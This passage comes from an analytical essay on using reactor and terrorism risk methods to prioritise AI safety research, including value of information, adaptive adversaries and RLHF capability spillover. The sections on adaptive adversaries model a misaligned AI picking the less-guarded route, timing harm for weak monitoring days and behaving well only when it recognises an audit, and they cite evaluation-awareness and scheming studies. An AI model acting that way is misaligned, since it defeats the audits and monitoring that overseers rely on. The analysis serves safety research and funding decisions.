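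## Reactor containment research that changed risk estimates

Some research changes what people know about failure rates without changing the rates themselves. Two well-documented examples from the nuclear industry concern the containment, the strong building that should hold in radioactive material if a reactor core melts. Early containment failures are especially dangerous because the release may reach people nearby before they can leave. Engineers feared two causes of early failure, a steam explosion inside the reactor vessel and molten fuel blown out of the vessel under pressure.

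### Steam explosions inside the vessel

When a core melts, fuel may fall into the water left at the bottom of the vessel and boil it explosively, which would drive a slug of water, metal and fuel upwards. In the worst case, the slug would tear off the top of the vessel and send it through the containment. Analysts call this "alpha-mode failure".

The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accident risks at US plants, put the probability that a core melt would cause a steam explosion that breaches containment at 0.01. NRC records give the range around that median as 0.0001 to 0.1. They also describe a later uncertainty study that arrived at 0.0001 with mid-range assumptions and at 1, meaning certain failure, with the most pessimistic ones. Its authors warned against treating the mid-range result as a best estimate.

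Simple physics could not settle whether molten fuel would break the reactor vessel or the containment. The fuel in a typical reactor holds up to about 100,000 megajoules of heat, and about 1,000 would be enough to break either one, according to NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of severe accidents at five US plants, completed in 1990. Experiments had typically used less than 40 pounds of melt, while a reactor could contain 280,000 pounds.

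In 1984, 13 experts began reviewing the evidence, and the NRC published their findings the next year in *A Review of the Current Understanding of the Potential for Containment Failure*. The NUREG-1150 team combined the experts' estimates with those of another researcher, whose analysis the experts had reviewed. Most of the experts divided the accident into steps and multiplied the probabilities, as Carlsmith later did for AI, but they disagreed widely about individual steps. Their estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3 for the chance that a large mass of melt would mix with the water, and from about 0.01 to 1 for the chance that a powerful explosion would then throw the vessel head hard enough to pierce the containment.

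The experts nevertheless agreed that the whole sequence was unlikely. The highest individual median was about 0.01, and two experts answered zero. Weighting all eleven sets of answers equally gave a combined median of 0.00004 for core damage at low pressure, 250 times lower than the 1975 figure.

Yet steam explosions still accounted for about half of the mean probability of early containment failure at Surry, a plant in Virginia. One reason is that other early failures had become very unlikely there. Another is that pessimistic experts raise a mean far more than a median. If one of eleven experts estimates 0.01 and the other ten estimate zero, the median is zero but the mean is 0.0009. A share of risk calculated from means therefore depends partly on how much the experts disagree.

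A second review group met in the mid-1990s. NRC's *A reassessment of the potential for an alpha-mode containment failure* (1996) reports that nine of its eleven experts considered the issue resolved from a risk perspective. They meant that the failure was very improbable and added little or nothing to a plant's overall risk. They also meant that reducing the remaining uncertainty was unlikely to change the failure's probability much, which is a reason to stop funding research even though some of the physics is still unknown.

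### Direct heating of the containment

The other danger arises if the vessel fails while still at high pressure. Molten fuel would then spray into the containment and rapidly heat the air, and burning hydrogen could raise the pressure further. Analysts first identified this "direct containment heating" in a 1981 study of the Zion plant in Illinois. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had no event for it, so no importance measure could have been used to identify it then.

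In the February 1987 draft of NUREG-1150, direct heating accounted for about 80% of the mean risk of early deaths at Surry, which is an FV of roughly 0.8. Its FV fell to about 0.17 in the final version, less than four years later.

NRC gives several reasons for the fall. In an important type of accident, where the plant loses all electrical power, the draft assumed that the vessel would stay at high pressure about 66% of the time. In the final version, a pipe, seal or valve failed first in 97% of cases and released at least some of the pressure. The final version also allowed for operators restoring power. It estimated that they would do so in 60% of cases at Surry and halt the accident in 90% of those, so just over half of these accidents would end before the vessel failed. Estimates of the pressure from direct heating fell only slightly for containments like Surry's.

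Recent research had strongly influenced the new assumptions about pressure, but they were still uncertain. They depended on parts failing early enough to relieve the pressure, which computer codes predicted but no experiment had confirmed. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also showed that core damage can progress far at high pressure without coming close to causing such a failure. At Sequoyah, a plant whose weaker containment relies on beds of ice to absorb steam, the estimated contribution of direct heating rose instead, from very minor in the draft to significant in the final version.

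NRC had meanwhile told plant owners they did not need to make major modifications until the research was complete. *Completion of Research to Address Direct Containment Heating Issue* (Thadani, 2000) describes the experiments that followed. Researchers at Sandia and Argonne national laboratories ejected melt into models of reactor containments at 1/40, 1/10 and 1/6 of full size, while a team at Purdue University studied how the melt moves. The tests repeatedly showed that rooms between the vessel and the main containment space trap most of the debris. The melt also meets only a small fraction of the escaping steam, so most of its heat never reaches the containment atmosphere.

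To convert these findings into probabilities, analysts first assigned distributions to the uncertain starting conditions, such as the mass of the melt. They then used a physical model to turn these into a distribution of pressures, which they compared with the building's "fragility curve", its chance of failing at each pressure. In *Resolution of the direct containment heating issue for all Westinghouse plants* (1996), Pilch, Allen and Klamerus considered the issue resolved at a plant if the probability of containment failure was below 0.1. A simpler screening calculation was enough if its result was below 0.01.

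Most plants with large containments had an estimated probability of containment failure below 0.001. The two highest estimates, given a core melt at high pressure, were 0.15 for Calvert Cliffs and 0.21 for Maine Yankee. These fell to about 0.02 after accounting for the roughly 0.1 chance that an accident starting at high pressure would still be at high or intermediate pressure when the vessel failed. Thadani concluded that some owners had been unnecessarily conservative in their own studies, and that most plants did not need emergency procedures to lower the pressure as a defence against direct heating.

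Containments with ice beds were substantially more likely to fail early, mainly because of burning hydrogen rather than direct heating. Igniters are meant to burn off the hydrogen safely, but they need electricity, so they do not work in a blackout. The NRC therefore focused on hydrogen at these plants and on whether the igniters should have backup power.

| Source | Steam explosion in the vessel | Direct heating of the containment |
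|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 0.01 per core melt, range 0.0001 to 0.1 | Not yet identified |
| NUREG-1150, 1990 | Median of 0.00004 for core damage at low pressure | 17% of early fatality risk at Surry, down from 80% in the 1987 draft |
| Final reviews, 1996 and 2000 | Nine of eleven experts considered it resolved | Failure probability below 0.001 at most plants with large containments |

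### Why FV was high before the research

The containment buildings changed little over this period. NRC notes that the two plants the Reactor Safety Study had examined later improved their equipment and procedures, which made core damage less likely. But the probabilities in the table mostly describe what happens after core damage, and they fell mainly because people learned more about that stage of an accident.

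In 1987, an FV of 0.8 for direct heating therefore partly reflected how little was known about it. An owner who took that figure literally might have paid to strengthen the building or install new equipment against a hazard that turned out to be small, when an experiment would have been a better use of the money. FV correctly identified direct heating as a subject for research, but it would have been just as high for a well-understood hazard that really did cause 80% of the risk, and more experiments on that hazard would have wasted money.

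### What it is worth to know more

Value of information is the expected gain from learning something before a decision. To calculate it, an analyst compares the best choice now with the best choice after each possible finding, weighted by that finding's probability.

Suppose that M, the probability of misalignment in the four-event model, is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. The mean is still 0.2. Suppose also that the benefits of deployment justify it if total risk is below 0.02, and that a developer who cancels deployment also stops using the model internally.

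Total risk is 0.069 × M. It is therefore 0.0014 if alignment is easy and 0.0262 if it is hard, with a mean of 0.0138. Without research, the developer deploys because 0.0138 is below 0.02. If research revealed M first, the developer would still deploy in the easy case but would cancel in the hard one, where the risk exceeds the benefit by 0.0062. The hard case has a probability of one half, so the research is worth:

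0.5 × (0.0262 − 0.02) = 0.0031

This figure already accounts for the benefits lost by cancelling. Expected risk falls by 0.0131, from 0.0138 to 0.0007, but the developer has an even chance of giving up benefits worth 0.02, an expected loss of 0.01. The net gain is 0.0031.

FV, RAW and Birnbaum importance assign no value to this research. Misalignment has an FV of 1, a RAW of 5 and a Birnbaum importance of 0.069 whether M is known to be exactly 0.2 or has any distribution with that mean. The formula for research that cuts a probability, Birnbaum importance times the expected cut, also gives zero because the study is equally likely to raise or lower M by 0.18.

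A real study would rarely settle the question. If its answer were right 80% of the time, a finding of "hard" would raise the estimate of M to 0.308 and total risk to 0.0213. The developer would cancel because the risk would be just above 0.02, but the study would be worth only 0.0006. A study that was right less than about 75% of the time would be worth nothing, because the estimated risk would stay below 0.02 even after a finding of "hard". Alignment tests that AI models can recognise may be this unreliable.

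The value also depends on what the decision is. If the developer's staff would keep using the model internally whatever the research found, cancelling deployment would avoid only the risk that deployment adds. In the hard case that risk is 0.0186, which is below 0.02, so the developer would deploy either way and even a perfect study of M would have no value for this decision.

### Uncertainty importance measures

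Risk analysts also use uncertainty importance measures, which look closer to what a funder needs because they rank events by how uncertain their probabilities are. Aven and Nøkland (2010), in *On the use of uncertainty importance measures in reliability and risk analysis*, explain that these measures reflect how much uncertainty about components contributes to uncertainty about the whole system. One example is the change in the variance of the system's reliability if the analyst ignores the uncertainty about one component. Iman and Hora (1990) compare three such measures in *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance for Use in Fault Tree System Analysis*, including one based on the expected reduction in variance.

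Unlike FV, these measures would give a high score to direct heating in 1987 and a low score to an equally large hazard that engineers understood well. But they do not account for the decision. In the table below, each event in the four-event model has two equally likely probabilities, with the same mean as before. For each event, the table compares the resulting standard deviation of total risk with the value of learning that event's probability, under three limits on acceptable risk.

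| Event | Possible probabilities | Possible total risk | Standard deviation | Value if limit is 0.015 | Value if limit is 0.02 | Value if limit is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, model misaligned | 0.02 or 0.38 | 0.0014 or 0.0262 | 0.0124 | 0.0056 | 0.0031 | 0 |
| D, monitoring misses | 0.02 or 0.18 | 0.0060 or 0.0216 | 0.0078 | 0.0033 | 0.0008 | 0 |
| A, audit misses | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.0079 or 0.0197 | 0.0059 | 0.0023 | 0 | 0 |
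| E, harm in internal use | 0 or 0.04 | 0.0100 or 0.0176 | 0.0038 | 0.0013 | 0 | 0 |

The standard deviations are the same for all three limits, but at a limit of 0.03 none of the four answers has any value, because the developer would deploy even after the worst one. A large spread therefore matters only if part of it falls on the other side of the limit.

The two approaches can also rank events differently. Suppose E had a 2% chance of being 0.2 and a 98% chance of being about 0.016. The standard deviation of total risk due to E would be 0.0049, still less than the 0.0059 due to A. But if E were 0.2, total risk would be 0.048, above the limit of 0.02, so learning the value of E would be worth 0.0006, while learning the value of A would be worth nothing.

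Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, point out that another advantage of value of information is that it has an absolute meaning as well as giving a ranking. An analyst can say that eliminating the uncertainty about some factor is worth 5,000 euros and compare that with the price of the study, which isn't possible with a share of variance.

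### Learning whether an event occurs

Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, object that importance measures show how much risk would change if an event occurred, but not whether the decision would. They propose a measure called "decision worth", which uses the same numbers as RAW and risk reduction worth together with the limit on acceptable risk. For a system that is acceptable now, it comes to:

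Decision worth = p × (R(1) − limit)

Decision worth is zero if R(1) is below the limit. With a limit of 0.02, M has a decision worth of 0.0098, D 0.0082, E 0.0036 and A 0.0018. This ranking differs from both the FV and RAW rankings.

Decision worth is the value of learning whether an event occurs. For M, learning whether the particular AI model about to be deployed is misaligned is worth 0.0098, about three times as much as learning whether M's probability is 0.02 or 0.38. Research that made such a check possible would therefore be worth more than research on how common misalignment is, if both were equally likely to succeed. The figures for D and E are harder to use, because nobody can know before deployment whether monitoring will miss a future act.

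If the system is unacceptable now, an event has a positive decision worth only if its absence would bring the risk below the limit. If the limit were 0.003, A, D and E would all have a decision worth of zero, because perfecting the audit or the monitoring would leave a risk of 0.004 and eliminating harm in internal use would leave 0.01. This is true even though the audit and the monitoring each have an FV of 0.71. Only favorable evidence about M could justify deployment. Borgonovo and Cillo conclude that the system needs a redesign if no event has a positive decision worth. Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith (2018) continue this work in *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance*, asking whether the parts that matter most to safety can also reverse the decision to accept a design.

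### When developers ignore bad news

All these calculations assume that someone acts on the result. A developer that has spent heavily on a model and expects a competitor to release one soon may deploy it whatever a study finds, in which case the study has no value for the deployment decision. If there is a 30% chance that the developer would cancel after a bad result, the value of learning M falls from 0.0031 to 0.0009.

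This is a serious objection to funding research on how dangerous AI models are. It is weaker for reactors because the NRC could require plant owners to make changes and had told them in advance that it was waiting for the research before drawing conclusions. A funder of alignment research can look for something similar, such as a regulator with the power to stop a release, or a developer that has stated beforehand which test result would make it cancel one. A record of the developer delaying releases after bad results would be better evidence than a promise.

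Commercial pressure also makes a developer more willing to act on good news than on warnings. If the limit on acceptable risk were 0.01, the developer in the example would currently hold the model back, but would deploy it after good news about M. A perfect study would then be worth 0.0043, and the developer would have a strong reason to act on it. With an unreliable study, eagerness to deploy is dangerous because the developer may accept a false reassurance and dismiss a correct warning.

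Funders can use the findings even if developers ignore them. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The first would cut M by 30%, and the second would reduce an unrelated risk by 0.004. With M at its mean of 0.2, the first project would reduce risk by 0.0041, so the funder chooses it. If a study showed that alignment was easy, the first project would reduce risk by only 0.0004, and the funder would switch to the second. If the study showed that alignment was hard, the first project would reduce risk by 0.0079, and the funder would keep it. Learning M before choosing therefore raises the expected reduction from 0.0041 to 0.0059, even though the developer deploys in every case.

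## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and adversaries that adapt

Research on reactor containments changed what engineers believed about molten fuel, but not how the fuel behaved. Terrorists, however, can study a country's defences and plan around them. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) nevertheless used nuclear safety methods to build a risk model of bioterrorism. The dispute that followed is relevant to any model of an AI system that might act strategically.

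### How the 2006 assessment worked

A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats to guide biodefence spending, including spending on research. DHS completed the first assessment in January 2006 and published its report that October, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. One basis DHS cited for its method was NUREG-1150, the study that re-estimated the danger of steam explosions and direct heating.

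The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths expected from their use in an attack. It used an event tree, which starts from an event and branches forward through the possible outcomes, whereas a fault tree works backwards from the harm. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* lists 17 stages in the tree. At five of them, the defenders had a chance to detect or interrupt the attack. The attackers decided the other 12, including the choice of target and agent.

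Experts assigned a probability to every branch, including those that represented attackers' decisions, and these probabilities could depend on earlier events in the tree. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gave the probability of one scenario, and combining that with the scenario's death toll gave its risk. In theory, each agent had up to 350 million paths, but many ended early, and the largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios.

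DHS then divided all the results by a constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. Its report did not give the constant, so readers could see each agent's share of the total but not whether the total was ten deaths or a million. FV and RAW have the same limitation because they are also ratios.

### The National Research Council's objections

DHS had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method. In its 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, the council's committee found mathematical errors, needless complexity and a model of disease spread that required data nobody had. The National Academies advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these faults.

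The committee's most general objection was that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Experts can supply facts about an attacker's resources and the technology, but the analyst should then work out which attack would best serve the attacker's aims, given the defences. The committee also wanted DHS to remove a stage that allowed for repeated attacks, because it believed the first attack would change every assumption in the model.

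The committee proposed three ways to model attackers' decisions. One of them, printed with the report, divides a limited budget between defences to minimise the greatest risk an attacker could then cause. The National Academies also discussed red teams, groups of people who play the attacker, but noted that such exercises can become large and complex. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS said it valued the review and would use any credible and substantiated input.

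### Whether a probability can describe a choice

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack, an earthquake or a pump failure. They recommended expected consequences as a first indicator of terrorism risk, calculated by multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and the harm if it does.

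Louis Anthony Cox criticised this formula in 2008. He and Gerald Brown later replied to Ezell and colleagues in the same journal with *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). They recall earlier objections that the formula ignores correlations between its three factors and does not show the costs and benefits of different defences. Their own objection is that an attacker may act on information the defender lacks, and may also use the defender's risk assessment.

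Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker might avoid the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, and so choose the third. The two attacks the experts considered most likely would then have a probability of zero. Another attacker might be unsure what would work and try whatever the defender ranks highest. A random ranking would then predict the attack just as well as the experts' ranking.

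Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can also do research. Brown and Cox give an example in which an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. The easier plan has a 60% chance of success and the harder one 30%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget defending against one plan, which would cut that plan's death toll to 100,000, or split the budget and cut each plan's toll to 200,000.

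An analyst who assumes that the attacker knows only these odds would predict the easier plan and concentrate the defence on it. But suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether the easier plan will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to the harder plan, with its 30% chance of success. The two defences would save:

- Concentrating on the easier plan: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives
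- Dividing the budget: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives

Dividing the budget is better here because it also protects against the plan the attacker would switch to. If the attacker's research could only move the easier plan's odds to 40% or 80%, and the harder plan's to 25% or 35%, the easier plan would always look better and the original advice would be right.

Brown and Cox add that better information can make attackers less of a threat, because an attacker who could research both plans would give up if neither would work, which happens 28% of the time in their example. However, every attack that went ahead would succeed, so the chance of a successful attack would be 72%, compared with 60% without the research.

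Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can give a probability of attack under present defences. But choosing between possible sets of defences requires the probability of attack under each one, which a single fixed figure does not provide.

Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the National Research Council's committee, developed an alternative with two colleagues. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) describes a decision tree in which the defender invests first, the attacker then chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Chance still determines whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it, and how much harm it does. An analyst can solve the tree from the end backwards, averaging over chance events and assuming that the attacker always chooses the most harmful option and the defender the least harmful.

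Parnell and colleagues demonstrated the model on a bioterrorism problem with invented data, so their results illustrate the method but don't measure any real risk. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), Parnell says that treating an adversary's decisions as random hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate those risks. The researchers still consider probabilistic methods important for assessing attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the consequences of an attack.

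### Letting a misaligned system choose its route

The four-event model shows what happens to the importance measures. In its original form, a misaligned AI system has a chance to cause harm both in deployment and in internal use. Suppose instead that it commits to one route, perhaps because a failed attempt would expose it, and picks the one more likely to succeed. The deployment route succeeds with probability A × D = 0.05, and the internal route with probability E = 0.02. Total risk is then:

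R = M × (the larger of A × D and E) = 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

This is lower than the original 0.0138 because the system no longer gets a chance on both routes.

An analyst following the 2006 method would give the choice of route a fixed probability. If experts considered the two routes equally likely, the calculated risk would be 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.007, which is 30% too low. If they correctly predicted that the system would choose deployment, the calculated risk would be 0.01, which is right for now. But the analyst would then conclude that perfect monitoring of deployment would eliminate the risk, when the system would actually switch to internal use, leaving a risk of 0.004.

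FV and RAW change as follows:

| Event | FV, original | FV, system chooses | RAW, original | RAW, system chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, model misaligned | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A, audit misses | 0.71 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2 |
| D, monitoring misses | 0.71 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| E, harm in internal use | 0.28 | 0 | 14.5 | 20 |

E now has an FV of 0 because the system would not use the internal route, so making that route safer changes nothing. Its RAW of 20 is still useful because it shows that the system would switch to the internal route if internal use became less safe. But RAW does not show that better monitoring could cause the same switch, even if internal use stayed the same.

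The next table shows what happens as research lowers the monitoring's miss rate and everything else stays the same.

| Monitoring's miss rate (D) | Route chosen | Total risk | FV of A and D | FV of E | Total risk in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Deployment | 0.010 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.0138 |
| 0.06 | Deployment | 0.006 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 0.04 | Either | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0.0079 |
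| 0.02 | Internal use | 0.004 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0060 |
| 0 | Internal use | 0.004 | 0 | 1 | 0.0040 |

Cutting the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.04 removes 60% of the risk, but further cuts have no effect. Below 0.04, the risk depends on E rather than on the miss rate, even though E's probability has not changed.

Risk is therefore no longer linear in D, so multiplying Birnbaum importance by the size of a change no longer gives the exact effect. At present, each percentage point cut from the miss rate lowers risk by 0.001. At that rate, cutting D from 0.1 to 0.003 would lower risk by 0.0097, but the actual reduction is 0.006.

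When D is 0.04, the two routes are equally likely to succeed, and A, D and E all have an FV of 0. Halving only D or only E would not reduce risk, because the system would use the other route. Halving both would cut total risk from 0.004 to 0.002, but a funder who scored the two projects separately would reject both. In the original model, projects on separate routes are useful by themselves.

A system may also be able to choose when to act. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough, so the success rate depends on the attacker's patience. If the monitoring misses 5% of harmful acts on nine days out of ten and 55% on the tenth, perhaps because of staffing, its average miss rate is 10%. But a misaligned system that could recognise the weak days and waited for one would face a miss rate of 55%. Total risk would then be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.055, more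 than five times the estimate based on the average. Research that made the monitoring more consistent could therefore be worth more than research that lowered its average miss rate.

### How strategic current AI systems are

To act like an adversary that adapts, an AI system would need harmful aims, some knowledge of the safeguards, and a tendency to behave differently where they are weak. Researchers have measured part of this knowledge through evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

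Such rates usually come from what a model writes while reasoning, so they miss any recognition that it does not express. They can also overstate the danger, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. In the loss-of-control study by Huang and colleagues, frontier models differed mainly in whether they acted on such recognition.

There is some evidence that models also respond to incentives. The covert actions in the anti-scheming study, and o3's behaviour when a high score would block its deployment, suggest that models sometimes adjust to a situation they have understood. Neither example shows that a model compares all the safeguards around it and picks the weakest, which the calculation above assumes.

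Even limited awareness would make the audit's miss rate depend on the system as well as on the audit. Suppose a misaligned model always behaves well when it recognises an audit, and the audit misses half of the misaligned models that do not recognise it. The miss rate is then 51% if 2% of misaligned models recognise the audit, and 60% if 20.6% do. This increase raises total risk from 0.0102 to 0.0121 in the version where the system chooses its route. In the second case, an audit that caught every misaligned model that did not recognise it would still miss 20.6%. Only research that makes tests harder to distinguish from real use could then improve the audit.

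Today's risk models handle such changes poorly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) states that current methods cannot adapt their probabilities.

### Choosing between fixed probabilities and a game

Fixed probabilities are still reasonable for AI systems whose failures are not strategic. Such a system might delete files because it misunderstood an instruction, or deceive users out of a habit that training reinforced. Better monitoring would catch more of these failures without causing others in their place, just as a better alarm does not make a pump fail in a different way. The original four-event model suits these systems better, because a model that assumes a strategic adversary would undervalue further improvements to monitoring.

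Game models also need assumptions about the opponent's goals, which are hard to check. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that experts may disagree about how much weight terrorists give to different objectives, and that analysts are often unsure which type of model to use. Terrorists' demands and past attacks provide some evidence of their goals. There is no comparable record for a misaligned AI system that is trying to hide its aims, and asking the system would not reliably reveal them.

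Assuming the worst avoids some of this difficulty, because the defender only has to identify the most harmful option. However, the defender can end up spending money to guard against an opponent who does not exist. *Adversarial risk analysis* is a compromise. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that does not assume common knowledge, so the two sides need not know each other's aims and beliefs. The analyst assigns probabilities to what the opponent might want and believe, and calculates the opponent's best choice in each case. The analysis then produces the probability of each attack, as the National Research Council's committee wanted, and this probability changes when the defences do.

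A rough version for the four-event model needs only one extra number, the chance that a misaligned system picks the route more likely to succeed. Otherwise the system picks one of the two routes at random. The table compares two invented projects that cost the same.

| Project | Change | Reduction if the system picks at random | Reduction if the system picks the better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better monitoring | D from 0.1 to 0.005 | 0.00475 | 0.00600 |
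| Improvements on both routes | D from 0.1 to 0.03, E from 0.02 to 0.015 | 0.00400 | 0.00700 |

Greatly improving monitoring is the better choice if systems pick a route at random, and improving both routes is better if they pick strategically. The two projects are equally good if there is about a 43% chance that a misaligned system picks the better route. A funder therefore only needs to judge whether this chance is above or below 43%, which doesn't require a full theory of what such a system wants.

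Experiments could help with that judgement. Researchers could strengthen one safeguard in a simulation, leave another unchanged, and count how often a model attempts harm by each route. If attempts on the strengthened route fell and attempts on the other rose, the model would be adapting, and the size of the shift would indicate by how much it adapts. If attempts on the other route stayed the same, fixed probabilities would be adequate for that model in that setting. The result might not hold for a more capable successor, so researchers would have to repeat the test.

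## Human-feedback training as safety research that also raised capability

A stronger safeguard can lead a misaligned system to choose another route to harm. Safety research can also raise risk if it helps developers build more capable AI systems, or build and deploy them sooner. This side effect is called capability spillover. A much-disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research and became a standard part of training commercial language models.

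In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly.

### From alignment research to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended the work he did on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had first written about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they rated highly.

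Christiano expected simple versions of human-feedback training to run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge consequences and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to respond. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to took no interest in these deeper problems because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. He wanted a working version so that people would start fixing its faults.

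The first project, in 2017, went better than Christiano expected, but an early trial with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team on language models in 2018, which completed its first RLHF project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some members then began that work and became a separate team. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

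### Christiano's assessment and his critics

In an assessment published in January 2023, Christiano judged that the early work had significant value. He argued that researchers can't easily make progress on harder alignment problems before they have basic solutions, and that they learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients.

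The main objection to RLHF was that it made AI more useful and profitable, and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano replied that RLHF had little effect on companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding back would only postpone progress, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

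A critic commenting on the post argued that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF accounted for most of its success. The critic saw little sign that others would have done the same work. Among organisations focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had its own RLHF programme, and many of its staff came from the same group.

Christiano thought that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how far language models had come. He had seen only modest differences between versions of GPT-3.5 trained with and without RLHF. He and the critic moved closer to agreement once the critic explained that the $10 billion was part of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion invested in AI. Christiano accepted that investment had increased by 2–5% and estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward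 by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because much of the new money would go directly towards general AI. The critic worried even more that Microsoft and Google would now race each other and make regulation harder.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon provided some evidence for the critic's view. It behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic called it "economically unviable", and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, imitation was a poorer substitute for RLHF than Christiano believed. This evidence is weak because it depends on the observer's guess.

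Other critics thought that RLHF hides problems instead of solving them, or that the whole approach cannot work for very capable systems. Christiano conceded that the second objection would be powerful if true, because most of the benefits would not be real. He also did not think that progress on RLHF was automatically progress on alignment, and he wanted researchers to show that their work addressed important failures.

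These estimates concern a past decision, since nobody deciding what to fund in 2026 can choose whether RLHF exists. The same question now arises in debates over how companies should divide their computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a minimum share of compute for safety research in August 2026 and recognised that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research computing goes to safety, but it based the figure on best-effort labels for a single week. A required minimum would also give companies a reason to label more of their ordinary work as safety research.

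### Why FV and RAW miss the side effect

FV and RAW change one event at a time and assume a coherent model, in which making a failure less likely never raises total risk. Even if that holds for every event in the model, a research project can still raise total risk, because it may make one failure less likely and another more likely.

If research halves the audit's miss rate (A) in the four-event model from 0.5 to 0.25 and nothing else changes, total risk falls from 0.0138 to 0.0089. But the same research might help companies deploy more capable systems sooner, before anyone knows how to align them, and so raise the probability of misalignment (M). With the better audit, total risk is 0.0445 × M. The benefit disappears if M rises from 0.2 to 0.31, and if M rises further, the research increases total risk.

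Recalculating FV and RAW after the research would not reveal the problem, because the audit's scores do not depend on M. An analyst could add an event for the early arrival of more capable systems, but FV and RAW would score that event and the audit separately, so neither score would measure the combined effect of a project that affects both.

More capable systems might also be better at evading the monitoring (D) or causing harm in internal use (E). The table gives the increases that would cancel the benefit of halving A.

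| What the research makes worse | Present probability | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| M, model misaligned | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| D, monitoring misses | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| E, harm in internal use | 0.02 | 0.045 |
| All three, by the same percentage | 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02 | 0.25, 0.125 and 0.025 |

To cancel the safety gain, M alone would have to rise by 55%, but a 25% rise in all three would be enough. Smaller safety gains are easier to cancel. If research cut the audit's miss rate by only 10%, M would have to reach just 0.215.

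When M is 0.31, total risk does not change. The extra misalignment alone raises risk by 0.0076 and the better audit alone lowers it by 0.0049, but the better audit also catches some of the additional misaligned models, which offsets the remaining 0.0027. A funder who just added the two separate effects would reject the project if M rose above 0.27, when the true limit is 0.31.

The estimates for ChatGPT were in weeks, so a funder would have to convert them into a change in M. If each extra year before dangerous systems arrive lets researchers lower M by 5 percentage points, losing 16 weeks, the top of the critic's range, would leave M at about 0.215 instead of 0.2. That would cancel a 10% cut in the audit's miss rate but only about a seventh of the benefit from halving it. On these invented figures, lost time alone is unlikely to outweigh a large safety gain. A race between companies could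 do more damage if it also led them to take less care.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) criticises older methods of risk analysis for tracing failures back along a chain of causes, which leaves out feedback loops and indirect influences such as competitive pressure and the cost of safety features. An analyst can include a spillover by changing several probabilities at once and recalculating total risk, as with Borgonovo's finite-change indices, but must first identify the spillover and estimate its size.

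### Judging safety relative to capability

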